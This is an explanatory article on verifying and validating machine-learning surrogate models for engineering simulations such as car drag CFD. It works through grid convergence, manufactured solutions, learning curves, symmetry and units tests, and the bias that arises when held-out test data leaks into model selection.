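# Verification and Validation of Machine-Learning Surrogate Models in Engineering

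## Surrogate models and the meaning of verification and validation

A surrogate model is a fast model that approximates the outputs of a simulation or experiment requiring much more time or resources. Engineers train it on existing results, then use it in place of further runs. Before relying on it, they need to know how large its errors can be. Engineers have long assessed computational models through verification, which checks that the software solves its mathematical problem correctly, and validation, which compares the model with physical measurements. They developed both practices for simulation codes based on physical laws, and these practices only partly fit models built from data.

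A car's drag, or air resistance, is a typical case. Engineers calculate it with computational fluid dynamics (CFD). The software divides the air around the car into millions of small cells and solves an approximate form of the Navier–Stokes equations, which express the conservation of mass and momentum in a fluid, in each one. Summing the pressure and friction over the car's surface gives the drag. Each simulation in DrivAerML, a public collection of 500 simulated cars, has about 160 million cells. One such simulation can take hours, as Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, while a surrogate returns the pressure and friction on a new shape in milliseconds to seconds. The slow simulation that supplies the surrogate's training data is called the reference simulation.

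*Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (Giacomini and Díez, 2026) treats surrogate modelling as function approximation. Let x stand for the inputs (the shape of the car, its speed) and R(x) for the output of the reference simulation. The surrogate is a function S that takes less computation to evaluate, with S(x) ≈ R(x). The difficulty is that the engineer knows R only at a limited number of points, and has to choose both the form of S and the measure of mismatch used to judge the fit.

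Three kinds of surrogate recur in engineering work:

- A Gaussian process predicts a new output from the known outputs of similar inputs, and supplies a variance that grows with distance from the training cases.
- A neural network passes the input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the data.
- A neural operator maps one whole function to another, such as the surface of a car to the pressure at every point on it, so that one trained model can in principle serve different meshes.

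Which surrogate suits a job depends mostly on the number of inputs and the amount of data. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) recommend Gaussian processes for predicting a single number from few inputs and limited data. Gaussian processes become intractable on large datasets without further approximation. Deep neural networks can handle many inputs but need a lot of data. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) similarly describes older statistical surrogates for car drag as attractive for early design screening but says they scale poorly as the geometry gets more complicated.

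Engineers want surrogates mainly for tasks that run the same model many times, such as design search. For *Faster by Design*, Thumiger, Bartezzaghi and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research and the race-car maker Dallara trained a surrogate on 625 simulations and used it to vary the angle of a racing car's diffuser, the upward-sloping rear part of the floor. The surrogate covered the whole range of angles in seconds, while the same sweep by CFD would take tens of thousands of core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). Drag rose steadily with the angle, while downforce levelled off beyond about 1.5 to 2 degrees, so the best compromise was between 1 and 2 degrees.

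Uncertainty studies also require many simulations. Suppose an engineer doesn't know a car's exact ride height or the crosswind it will face, and wants the spread of drag over 10,000 plausible combinations. At five hours each, the simulations would take more than five years if run one after another. A surrogate that takes one second per case would finish in under three hours.

### How accurate, and for what

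The quantity of interest is the output on which the engineering decision depends, such as the drag of a car or the margin between the stress in a metal bracket and the stress that would break it. Jakeman and colleagues point out that where the model has to be accurate also depends on its purpose. A design search needs good predictions along the optimiser's path through the possible designs, whereas a risk assessment needs them across many conditions.

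The broader notion of context of use covers the question the model will help to answer, the conditions under which it will be used, and its part in the decision. Before testing their surrogate, Dallara's engineers set two limits on its error in drag, a looser "usability" limit for quick exploration of concepts and a stricter one for replacing CFD in certain design phases. Across the 20 parts of the car's surface, the surrogate met the looser limit on all 20 and the stricter one on 18. Whether the same errors were acceptable therefore depended on how the surrogate would be used.

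This principle predates learned surrogates. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) based its *Guide for Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulation* (1998) on the premise that no fixed level of accuracy suits every simulation. ASME's *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022), the mechanical engineers' current standard for these terms, likewise ties the evidence for a model to its context of use. In this vocabulary, credibility is how much the evidence justifies trusting a model's predictions in a given context of use.

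### Verification and validation in engineering

The AIAA's definitions are the usual starting point in fluid dynamics, and the NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, on NASA's website, reproduces them. Verification is the process of determining that a model's implementation accurately represents the developer's conceptual description of the model and the model's solution. Validation is the process of determining how far the model is "an accurate representation of the real world" for its intended uses. Engineers summarize verification as checking that they are solving the equations right, and validation as checking that they are solving the right equations.

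*Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002) traces the history of the two terms. Operations researchers, who modelled factories, markets and military conflicts, first debated them in the 1960s and early 1970s, and the Society for Computer Simulation published the first definitions. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) then defined validation differently, as testing a program to ensure that it meets specified requirements. The AIAA adopted the US Defense Department's definition of validation and slightly changed its definition of verification to include the accuracy of the numerical solution.

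Software engineers still normally use the IEEE definition of validation, so a software team can truthfully report that it has validated a drag surrogate without any wind tunnel tests.

Two consequences of the AIAA definitions matter for surrogates. First, validation applies to a model for a range of uses, never to the software itself. The NPARC Alliance's *Validation Assessment* limits it to applications for which experimental data exist. Second, verification comes before validation. Oberkampf and Trucano use this order because several errors can cancel one another and make a model appear validated. For example, a coarse mesh that overpredicts drag by 3% can hide a turbulence model that underpredicts it by 3%, until someone refines the mesh.

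### Training, tuning and test sets

In machine learning, "validation" has yet another meaning. Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the model's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, to the training set. They use the second part, which most machine-learning papers call the validation set, to choose settings and compare candidate models. They use the third part, the held-out test set, only to score the final model.

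Nerrise and colleagues, for example, set aside ten "validation" simulations and ten test simulations for most of the vehicle families they studied. They stopped training when the error on the validation simulations no longer improved, kept the version of the model with the lowest error on them, and scored that version on the test simulations. This "validation" involved only computer simulations, not physical cars. From here on, "tuning set" means the data used to choose settings, and "validation" means only a comparison with physical measurements.

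*Faster by Design* uses "validation" in another sense. Its subtitle refers to "Expert-Validated CFD", meaning that Dallara's aerodynamicists checked each simulated configuration against the load trends they expected. This is a sensible way to catch faulty simulations, but agreement with experts' expectations is weaker evidence than agreement with measurements.

Modelers hold back some data to detect overfitting, in which a model matches its training data closely but does badly on new cases. As an invented example, suppose the drag coefficient (drag force scaled for size and speed) of a wing rises in a straight line with its angle, from 0.300 at 0 degrees to 0.330 at 3 degrees. Four simulations, at 0, 1, 2 and 3 degrees, stop slightly before they converge and return 0.302, 0.308, 0.322 and 0.328. A cubic polynomial passes exactly through all four points, so its training error is zero, while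 the best straight line misses them by up to 0.0024. At 0.5 and 2.5 degrees, which neither model was fitted to, the polynomial is wrong by 0.0020 because it has reproduced the scatter along with the trend. The straight line is wrong by only 0.0008 at both angles, so choosing the model with the lower training error would mean choosing the worse one.

A tuning set would have revealed the problem with the polynomial. But when someone tries many candidates on one tuning set and keeps the best, the chosen candidate will tend to be one that happens to suit those particular cases, so its score on them will be too optimistic. A separate test set is therefore needed to evaluate it. Leakage is any route by which information about the test cases reaches the model or the people tuning it.

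### Four errors between the car and the prediction

The engineer wants to know the drag of a physical car, and even a perfectly clean test score leaves most of that question unanswered. Four errors separate the car's drag from the surrogate's output.

1. The equations differ from reality. Most CFD replaces the finest eddies of the flow with a turbulence model, which is an approximation.
2. The simulation solves those equations only approximately, on a finite mesh and with a finite number of steps.
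3. The surrogate misses the simulation on familiar cases, meaning inputs similar to its training data.
4. The surrogate misses the simulation by more on unfamiliar cases.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) distinguish similar links, which they call model, numerical and code (or interpolation) uncertainty. They count extrapolation beyond the training data as one source of code uncertainty, so separating errors 3 and 4 is a matter of convenience. The separation is useful because a test set of cases similar to the training data measures error 3 but not error 4.

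Write T for the true drag of the physical car, M for the exact solution of the simulation's equations, R for the reference simulation and S for the surrogate. The total error splits up exactly:

S − T = (S − R) + (R − M) + (M − T)

The last bracket is error 1 and the middle one error 2. The first bracket holds errors 3 and 4. With invented drag coefficients for two cars:

| | Familiar car | Unfamiliar car |
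|---|---|---|
| T, physical car | 0.300 | 0.340 |
| M, exact solution of the equations | 0.288 | 0.330 |
| R, reference simulation | 0.291 | 0.332 |
| S, surrogate | 0.293 | 0.306 |
| Error against the simulation | 0.7% | 7.8% |
| Error against the physical car | 2.3% | 10.0% |

Scoring a surrogate against simulation data compares S only with R. In the car example, the difference is 0.7%, and more simulated test cases would not reveal that the surrogate is 2.3% away from the real car. Jakeman and colleagues therefore class such tests as verification. In practice, nobody has M, and T is known only through measurements, which have their own errors.

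The familiar car also shows that the simulation score can be a misleading target. If the developers improved the surrogate until it reproduced the simulation perfectly, it would return 0.291. Its error against the simulation would fall to zero, but its error against the physical car would rise from 2.3% to 3.0%, because the old surrogate's error had been cancelling part of the simulation's. Developers can't rely on errors cancelling, so surrogates still need to be accurate, but once a surrogate matches the simulation more closely than the simulation matches reality, improving the match further brings little benefit. Thumiger and colleagues accept that their simulations differ from reality, for instance in where the flow separates from the surface, and propose correcting the surrogate with wind-tunnel and track data.

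Error 4 can be much larger than the others. Nerrise and colleagues tested GeoTransolver, a neural network trained on 436 DrivAerML cars, and found an average drag error of 0.84% on 48 further cars from that collection and 50% on cars from another collection, DrivAerNet++, before any retraining. Unfamiliar shapes explain only part of that gap. The second collection also used a different turbulence model, a coarser mesh and a lower air speed, so the two sets of simulations might give different drag values even for the same car. A surrogate's applicability domain is the range of inputs for which there is evidence that it is accurate enough. This domain can end abruptly. For example, Thumiger and colleagues mark a diffuser angle of 4 degrees as outside their surrogate's domain because no training case lay near it.

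### Why a surrogate needs different checks

Jakeman and colleagues describe conventional simulation as deductive and machine learning as inductive, and most of the differences in how they are checked follow from that. The developers of a CFD code derive what the program should compute from conservation laws, which hold for a van as much as for a saloon. The developers of a surrogate infer a relationship from examples, and that relationship need not be causal or satisfy conservation of mass. If the examples were all saloons, the surrogate has no other basis for its predictions about a van.

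Because a conventional solver is built by deduction, numerical theory can predict how fast a correct code approaches the exact solution as the mesh gets finer, and a tester can check the code against that rate. With a second-order method, halving the cell size should cut the error to about a quarter. If it does not, there is a bug or the mesh is still too coarse. Except in special cases, theory predicts no such rate for neural networks. Jakeman and colleagues add that a network's error often stops falling as data and network size grow, because training settles on a solution that is only locally the best. Training the same network from different random starting weights can also give different models, whereas an engineer would be alarmed if a steady CFD calculation behaved like that.

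The training data also need checking. A surrogate with bug-free code will still be wrong if some of its training simulations failed to converge or if they cover the wrong designs, so its developers have to examine the training set as carefully as a CFD developer examines equations. Other checks, such as software testing and comparison with measurements, carry over with little change.

CFD and surrogate models differ in degree. CFD is partly inductive too, because its turbulence models contain constants that specialists have adjusted to fit experiments, a step the AIAA calls calibration. Some surrogates also have physical laws built into their training. But a race-car simulation with a customised turbulence model, such as Dallara's, still rests on equations that apply to new shapes, and a surrogate trained on its output does not inherit those equations.

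## Verifying that a learned model was built correctly

A surrogate can be wrong because of a bug in its own code or errors in the simulations it was trained on, so verification starts with the simulations. Roy's *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* divides this work into code verification and solution verification. Code verification looks for mistakes in the simulation program, and developers generally do it once for each set of options. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular result, so engineers have to repeat it for every simulation that differs significantly from earlier ones.

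### Manufactured solutions

To test a program, a developer needs a problem with a known answer, but complicated equations have few exact solutions. The method of manufactured solutions therefore starts with an answer the developer chooses. The developer substitutes it into the equations and works out the extra source term that would make it an exact solution. The program then solves the equations with that source term on several grids, and the developer compares the output with the chosen answer. The answer need not be physically realistic, because the test concerns only the mathematics.

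Take heat flowing along a bar of length 1, with conductivity k = 1 and both ends held at zero. The temperature u obeys −k u″ = s, where s is the heating along the bar. The developer picks u = sin(πx), which requires s = π² sin(πx). A standard second-order program with 10 cells gives 1.0083 at the middle of the bar, where the right answer is 1. With 20 cells it gives 1.0021. If E₁ and E₂ are the errors on the fine and coarse grids, and r is the ratio of their cell sizes, the observed order of accuracy is

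p = ln(E₂/E₁) / ln r

which here comes to about 2.0, as theory predicts. Now suppose a typing mistake sets the conductivity to 0.99. The two results become 1.0184 and 1.0122, and the observed order drops to 0.6. Roy ranks this comparison of orders as the strictest test of a code. Weaker tests check only that the error shrinks, or that it is small, or that the output looks right to an expert.

### Grid refinement and the GCI

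Nobody knows the exact drag of a real car shape, so solution verification relies on the trend across grids. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the results on a fine, a medium and a coarse grid, with cell sizes that differ by a factor r each time. The observed order is then

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

Richardson extrapolation uses this order to estimate the result on an infinitely fine grid:

f₀ ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂)/(rᵖ − 1)

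The grid convergence index (GCI) turns the same correction into an error band around f₁, widened by a safety factor F:

GCI = F |f₂ − f₁| / (rᵖ − 1)

Patrick Roache proposed the grid convergence index in *Perspective* (1994) as a uniform way to report grid studies. Many engineers divide it by the fine-grid solution, f₁, and quote the result as a percentage.

Suppose a wing's drag coefficient is 0.0104, 0.0098 and 0.0096 on three successively finer grids, with a refinement factor r of 2 at each step. The differences are 0.0006 and 0.0002, so the observed order of convergence is p = ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.58 and rᵖ = 3. The extrapolated drag coefficient is 0.0095. With a safety factor of 3, the grid convergence index (GCI) is 3 × 0.0002 / 2 = 0.0003, or about 3% of the fine-grid result.

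Sources differ on the safety factor. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on NASA's website, recommends 3 for a study with two grids and 1.25 for three or more. Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, use 1.25 only when the observed order is within 10% of the theoretical one. The wing's order of 1.58 is 21% below the theoretical 2, so their rule gives 3. A case in Dovelos (2026), *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, supports the stricter rule. Dovelos had already determined the electrical impedance of an electrode for treating heart tissue to eight digits. On a mesh with no extra refinement at the electrode's corners, the observed order was only 1.09, and the error band contained the true impedance with a factor of 3 but narrowly missed it with 1.25.

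The tutorial also suggests checking that the grids are fine enough by testing whether the GCI grows by a factor of rᵖ from the finer pair of grids to the coarser pair. With three grids, this check is almost uninformative because the formula for p already guarantees the result. In the tutorial's example, the ratio of actual to expected growth is 1.002 instead of 1 only because the two GCIs are divided by slightly different results. Adding a fourth grid or comparing p with the theoretical order is more informative.

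A grid study also can't show whether the program is solving the right equations. The faulty heat program gives 1.0184, 1.0122 and 1.0106 on 10, 20 and 40 cells. These values converge at second order, but to the wrong answer. Dovelos planted five one-line bugs in a correct solver, and all five versions converged, including one whose result was only 0.2% off. The results of a program written by a language model also converged, to a value more than a million times too small, even though the program never solved the equation. Manufactured solutions catch many such mistakes, which is why *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) uses them alongside grid refinement to audit its solvers.

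Any remaining error enters the surrogate's training data. If a team ran all its wing simulations on the medium grid, the surrogate would learn a drag of 0.0098 where the equations give about 0.0095. Held-out simulations on the same grid would share the 3% error. Kirsch and colleagues therefore computed the GCI for the airfoil simulations used to build their surrogate and included it as one term of the validation uncertainty.

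Developers can also use grid error to decide when to stop improving a surrogate. Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) report that in *AeroZoo*, NVIDIA's collection of 3,815 simulated flows, the velocity error of ISLA, their most accurate type of network, is about six times the change caused by refining the mesh. That surrogate's error could therefore fall considerably before the mesh becomes the limit.

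### Why a neural network has no such test

Most neural networks have no known convergence rate to test against, although Jakeman and colleagues note that theory gives one for some other surrogates, including Gaussian processes and certain polynomial expansions. Networks also have no single quantity, like cell size, that an engineer can refine step by step, because there is no general rule for how much wider or deeper a network should become as the data grows. Richardson extrapolation assumes that error changes smoothly and has a single cause, but a network's size, the choice of data and randomness in training all affect its error at once.

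Developers usually verify a surrogate by reporting its error on test data. Jakeman and colleagues consider this insufficient because a single score doesn't show how the error would change with more data or a larger model. They recommend adapting both stages of verification. In code verification, developers train the model on simple problems with known answers, then vary the data, the random seed and the starting weights. In solution verification, they repeat these experiments on realistic benchmarks. If a full study would take too many resources, developers should at least run the experiments at the model size and amount of data they intend to use.

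### Recovering a known function

The simplest test takes its data from a known formula, such as the rule that a thin wing's lift coefficient is 2π times its angle of attack in radians. The developer trains the model on some points and measures its error at others. *Deep Learning for Singular PDEs* (2026) applies the same idea to a network that solves a differential equation directly, using a manufactured solution as the known answer. One term in the original equation grows without limit near the boundary. The manufactured problem does not reproduce this growth, so the test supplements the original experiment but does not replace it. Failure on an easy problem is strong evidence of a bug, though success is only weak evidence that the model will work on a hard one.

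Jakeman and colleagues also recommend generating data from a random instance of the model itself. The developer gives a network random weights, computes its outputs for a set of inputs, and trains a second network of the same design on those inputs and outputs. The second network is capable of a perfect fit, so if it does badly, the cause must be too few cases, poor optimisation or a bug, rather than its size. With a polynomial, the developer can compare the recovered coefficients with the originals. With a neural network, comparing predictions is better, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the list of weights but not the output.

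This test misses mistakes common to both networks. If a bug makes the program ignore the car's ride height, both networks will ignore it, and the second can still match the random one perfectly. Data from an outside formula that depends on ride height would expose the bug.

### Repeated training

Training the same network several times with different seeds (the numbers that start the random-number generator) shows how much of a result is due to chance. Kirsch and colleagues ran their airfoil network 100 times, which gave between three and seven predictions at each angle of attack. They took the gap between the largest prediction and the mean as the surrogate's uncertainty. This measure ignores predictions far below the mean, and it tends to grow with the number of predictions, so a standard deviation would be easier to compare across angles.

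Random seeds matter most when two models have similar accuracy. On AeroZoo's randomly chosen test cases, six training runs of GeoTransolver gave a mean velocity error of 15.2% of the inlet speed, and six of ISLA gave 8.2%. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.2 percentage points for each, so chance can't explain the gap. On the hardest test sets, which contained unfamiliar types of flow, the standard deviation reached about a quarter of the error. With only two or three seeds per model, Sharpe and colleagues could not tell which network was more accurate on several of these sets.

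The random choice of training cases also affects the error, so Jakeman and colleagues recommend reporting the error for several different samples of the data. Neither kind of repetition reveals a fault that all the runs share. For example, if the data export swaps two velocity components, a hundred networks can all give nearly the same wrong answer.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots the error on a fixed test set against the number of training cases. If the curve is still falling, more simulations should help. If it is flat, the developers need to change something else, and the curve alone doesn't show what.

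Sharpe and colleagues drew such curves for DrivAerML, the collection of simulated cars described earlier. They trained a neural network called Transolver on up to 400 cars to predict the pressure over a car's surface, and tested it on 48. The best model's error over the whole surface was 3.9% of the pressure itself. They also varied the size of the network and the amount of computation used in training.

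| Change | Effect on the test error |
|---|---|
| From 20 to 354 million parameters, with 400 cars | Stays between 4.07% and 4.18%, a spread of 2.6% |
| Four times the training computation, with 400 cars | Falls by 3.8 to 4.1% |
| From 100 to 200 cars | Falls by 11% |
| From 200 to 400 cars | Falls by 12% |
| A different random seed | Varies by 3.5% |

Making the network almost 18 times larger changed the error less than changing the seed did. The larger networks had the same computing budget as the smaller ones, so some of them may have needed longer training. But when Sharpe and colleagues extrapolated to unlimited network size and computation with 400 cars, they got an error of 3.8%, barely below the 3.9% already achieved.

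They then looked for the source of the remaining error. When they trained the network on a single car, its error on that car fell to about 0.9%, so difficulty representing the fine detail of the pressure was not the main obstacle. They also considered noise in the data. DrivAerML averages an unsteady flow over a few seconds, and a different few seconds would give slightly different pressures, which no model can predict from the shape alone. They estimated this noise at about 1.7%, with a plausible range of 0.8% to 2.5%. Independent errors add as squares, so removing the noise from a 3.9% error would leave about 3.5%. Most of the error therefore seems to come from applying what the network learned on some cars to others, and training on more cars reduces it. Three different network designs also reached nearly the same error at 400 cars, which suggests that the data is the limit.

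The benefit of adding more data is much less certain. In one formula fitted to the results, the error levels off at 3.1%, however many cars the training set includes. Another formula has no floor and better fits the results for 100 cars or more. Going from 400 to 800 cars would cut the error by roughly 7% under the first formula and 12% under the second. Halving the error would be impossible under the first and take about 19,000 cars under the second. Each training set also contained the smaller ones, so the curve does not show how much a different choice of 100 cars would matter.

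The factor that limits accuracy differs between surrogates. For the electrode problem, Dovelos raised the number of training cases for a neural operator from 64 to 256, and the bounds on its error stayed about 0.9 to 1.4% wide. Doubling the number of wave patterns the network could use in each direction narrowed them to between 0.57% and 0.84%, so the limit was the network. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a simulation of a collapsing star. A network with 6.3 million parameters did worse than one with 1.8 million, which the paper takes as a sign of too little data. Poor training of the larger network could produce the same result, so developers need to vary data, size and training time separately before deciding which to increase.

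### Conservation, symmetry and units

Metamorphic testing checks whether two outputs of a model are related as they should be, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answer for either. For example, if an engineer mirrors a symmetrical flow problem, the predicted flow should be mirrored too. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, applied this test to a network that predicts flow past a cylinder one time step at a time. The network's typical error over one step was about 2%, but on a symmetrical mesh, its prediction for the mirrored flow differed from the mirror image of its original prediction by 110%. That mesh had no cylinder, so the size of the discrepancy is not typical of normal use, but the network had clearly not learned the symmetry.

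A careless check can make a good model look wrong. Conservation of mass requires the fluid entering each small region to balance the fluid leaving it. On the coarse cylinder mesh, even the reference simulation appeared to break this rule, because the formula for measuring the imbalance has its own numerical error. Li and colleagues could only check that the network's imbalance was no worse than the simulation's. For fast flow over a wing section, they rejected the constant-density form of the rule as a check because it was false there, with the air's density varying by a factor of about 2.25.

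To test these checks, they planted ten faults in the cylinder model and its data handling. The checks caught five. The mass check detected wrong boundary conditions and outputs left in the network's internal scaling. The mirror check detected swapped velocity components and scrambled mesh connections. No check detected an output multiplied by a constant, whether 1.1 or 4, because the constant multiplies both outputs in the mirror test and the mass imbalance stayed below the alarm threshold. An ordinary comparison with held-out simulations would catch this fault easily.

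Dimensional analysis gives another relation to test. At low speeds, the drag coefficient depends on the shape and on the Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by the air's kinematic viscosity. Doubling a car's size and halving its speed should therefore leave the predicted coefficient unchanged. Networks don't learn this easily. On AeroZoo, which covers bodies from 2 centimetres to 20 metres long, GeoTransolver trained on raw metres and metres per second had a mean velocity error of 47.5% of the inlet speed, compared with 44.0% for assuming uniform flow everywhere. The network's error fell to 15.2% once the developers scaled every case by its own length and speed.

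A units check does not catch an error that scales every value by the same factor. If the data export leaves out the density of air, every pressure in the training and test data is wrong by the same factor, so the held-out error will look normal.

### Testing the data pipeline

Catching that kind of mistake requires software tests on the path from the solver's files to the network and back. The easiest is a round-trip test. Kirsch and colleagues multiplied drag by 100 before training because the raw values gave poor accuracy, so their program had to divide by 100 afterwards. A test can scale a known drag, unscale it and check that it is unchanged.

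AeroZoo's developers write each case to disk, reload it and compare every array with the original. They also recompute the centre of each cell from the geometry, and compare body forces calculated from the released files with a separate table of forces. The forces agree to within a few parts in a million. This comparison exposes a missing density or a surface that points the wrong way, if the table comes from the solver and not from the exported files. The checks still missed gaps in the boundary meshes of 3,396 of the 3,815 cases, which version 1.3 of the collection had to close.

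Jakeman and colleagues point out that two software testing practices work poorly for learned models. Code coverage, the share of the program that the tests run, means less when the model's decisions depend on learned weights. Because training is random, a test of the whole system has to compare several runs with an expected range, whereas a test of a conventional program can often check for one exact number.

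The tests should also check for missing training data. Of 4,360 planned AeroZoo simulations, 208 failed checks and 337 ran out of time. Of those timeouts, 230 were in the highest tenfold range of Reynolds numbers, so the training data is sparse there. Counting only the finished files would not reveal this, but AeroZoo lists every planned case with its outcome, so users can see which cases are missing.

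### Bounding the error of a single prediction

For some equations, including those in the electrode problem, an engineer can do better than these tests by calculating a guaranteed error bound for each prediction. Any voltage field with the correct values at the electrode and the ground gives a lower bound on the impedance, and any current field that conserves charge gives an upper bound. Dovelos trained networks to predict both fields, and a separate program computed the two bounds, including the effect of rounding. The program doesn't need a reference simulation or the networks' weights.

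With small networks that combined a few basic field patterns, the bounds always contained the true impedance. They were at most 0.0021% apart inside the training range and between 0.3% and 25% apart outside it. With a larger neural operator on a mesh with cells as thin as one nanometre, the gap between the bounds was more than 1,000 times the impedance itself, even though the typical voltage error was only 0.36 millivolts in a one-volt field. Across such a thin cell, even a small voltage error implies a very large false electric field.

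Dovelos later brought this operator's bounds below 1% by moving its output to a better mesh and retraining a larger version. The prediction and its check then took about 1.4 seconds, compared with 1.8 for a conventional solution and its check, but the conventional bounds were at least 200,000 times tighter. The time saved might be greater on larger problems. The method also requires linear, steady equations with a mathematical structure that the equations for turbulent flow around a car do not have.

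## Keeping the held-out dataset out of tuning

Engineers can calculate a guaranteed error bound for only a few kinds of equation, so they usually judge a surrogate by its error on a held-out test set. That error is a fair estimate only if nobody used the test cases to make decisions about the model. Few teams train on their test data, but many break this condition in smaller ways.

### What a test score estimates

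Suppose an engineer will use a surrogate on some population of cases, such as every car within a certain range of shapes and speeds. The true error μ is the mean error over that whole population. Nobody can compute it, so the engineer draws n cases at random, runs the reference simulation on each and averages the surrogate's errors:

Ê = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

If the model was final before anyone looked at these test cases, each error has expected value μ, and so does their average. The average is therefore an unbiased estimate of μ, though it may be too high or too low for a particular draw. It typically misses μ by about s = σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the error from case to case and n is the number of cases. If σ is 1 percentage point, the typical miss is 0.1 points with 100 cases and 0.2 points with 25.

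Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a held-out error estimate is valid because the model is independent of the held-out data. Any decision that uses the test scores breaks this independence. Training on the test cases is the extreme example, but choosing between two finished models using their test scores breaks it too.

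### Picking the best of many models

Let model j have a true error μⱼ and a test score Êⱼ = μⱼ + εⱼ, where the noise εⱼ averages zero. A team tests k models and reports the lowest score. The lowest of several numbers is never larger than any one of them, so

E[min Êⱼ] ≤ min μⱼ

For any kind of noise, the reported score is on average no higher than the true error of the best model, and usually lower.

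To find the size of the bias, suppose all k models have the same true error μ and independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The chance that all k noise terms lie below z standard deviations is Φ(z)ᵏ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. The expected value of the largest is therefore

m(k) = ∫ z · k φ(z) Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ dz

The normal distribution is symmetrical, so the luckiest low score is as far below μ as the unluckiest high score is above it:

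E[min Êⱼ] = μ − s · m(k)

For 100 models, m is 2.51. If each has a true error of 2.0% and the noise is 0.1 percentage points, the lowest measured error will be about 1.75%. The model with that error is no better than the others, and its error on new test cases would be about 2.0%.

Independent noise is a pessimistic assumption. Models tested on the same cases tend to struggle with the same ones, so an unusually hard test set raises all their scores together. This shared noise can't affect which model wins. If the noise of any two models has correlation ρ, only the part they do not share contributes to the bias, which shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

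| Models compared | Expected best score, independent noise | Expected best score, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 2 | 1.94% | 1.98% |
| 10 | 1.85% | 1.95% |
| 100 | 1.75% | 1.92% |
| 1,000 | 1.68% | 1.90% |

The bias grows slowly with the number of models, because m(k) is at most √(2 ln k). Comparing 10 models produces more than half as much bias as comparing 100.

In practice, some models are better than others. Suppose the true errors of the 100 models vary around 2.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the same as the independent noise in their test scores. The model with the lowest test error will then score about 1.65% on average, and its true error will be about 1.82%. Choosing on the test set finds a better model than average, but half of the apparent improvement is luck. If one model's true error is a full percentage point lower than the rest,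 it will have the lowest score on almost any test set, and that score will be almost unbiased.

Small test sets make the problem worse. With 25 cases instead of 100, the noise doubles, and the best of 100 equally accurate models appears to score 1.5%.

### How test data leaks in

The most direct way for held-out data to enter tuning is through using the test error to choose the model. In *Towards certification*, Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024) set out a ten-step pipeline, developed with Airbus, for checking neural networks in industry. In their example, a network predicts reserve factors, which indicate how close a fuselage panel is to failing. They divide the data 80/20 into training and test sets, with no separate tuning set. They suggest choosing the number of epochs (passes through the training data) by plotting the test error against it and finding where the error reaches a flat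 minimum. They also use the test error to guide the size of the network, which inputs to drop and whether more training data would help.

The final test error under this procedure is the lowest of many. Scores from neighbouring epochs are strongly correlated, which limits the bias from choosing the best epoch. The example has about a million test points, so the sampling noise is probably tiny. A team that followed the same steps with 50 simulations could not count on such low noise.

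Two other suggestions in the pipeline could distort the score on a test set of any size. Lacasa and colleagues propose removing cases outside the surrogate's applicability domain from both the training and test sets, and one way they define the domain is to train a classifier to recognise cases with large errors. If a team trained that classifier on its test errors, it would be removing test cases the model predicts badly, and the average error would fall without any improvement in the model. Lacasa and colleagues also propose generating extra training data from test cases in regions of the aircraft that are missing from the training data. Unless the team then replaced those test cases, it would be testing the model on near copies of its training data.

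Preprocessing is a less obvious way for test cases to influence the model. Developers usually rescale each input to a similar range, using its mean and standard deviation. If they compute these from all the data, the test cases affect the scaling of the model's inputs. Lacasa and colleagues warn against this and compute the scaling from the training set alone. In a large dataset the difference may be negligible, because adding 200 test cases to 1,000 training cases hardly changes a mean.

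Principal component analysis can leak much more information about the test data. It compresses large outputs, such as the pressure at a million points on a car, into a few numbers by finding the patterns that account for most of the variation. Suppose developers have 20 pressure fields and hold out four for testing. If they find the patterns from all 20 fields, a surrogate that uses 19 patterns plus the average field can in principle reproduce the four test fields exactly. The pressure on a new car will contain details that no combination of the patterns can match, and the test score will not include that error.

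Feature selection, the choice of which inputs to use, can make a worthless model look useful if it draws on the held-out data. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases. Each case had 10,000 random input variables and a random yes-or-no label, so no model could be expected to predict new labels with more than 50% accuracy. They kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both datasets and a size of at least 0.01 in each. A vote among 500 of these variables predicted the label with over 63% accuracy on both the training and held-out data.

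About 5% of the variables, or 500, pass the filter by luck. In the held-out data, their average correlation with the label is about 0.015. Added together, they shift the total by about 7.6 in the right direction, against a random scatter of √500 ≈ 22, which is enough to get 63% of the labels right. Each variable contributes very little, but the filter selected variables whose chance correlations add up. Cross-validation does not fix this if the developers have already used the same data to choose the variables.

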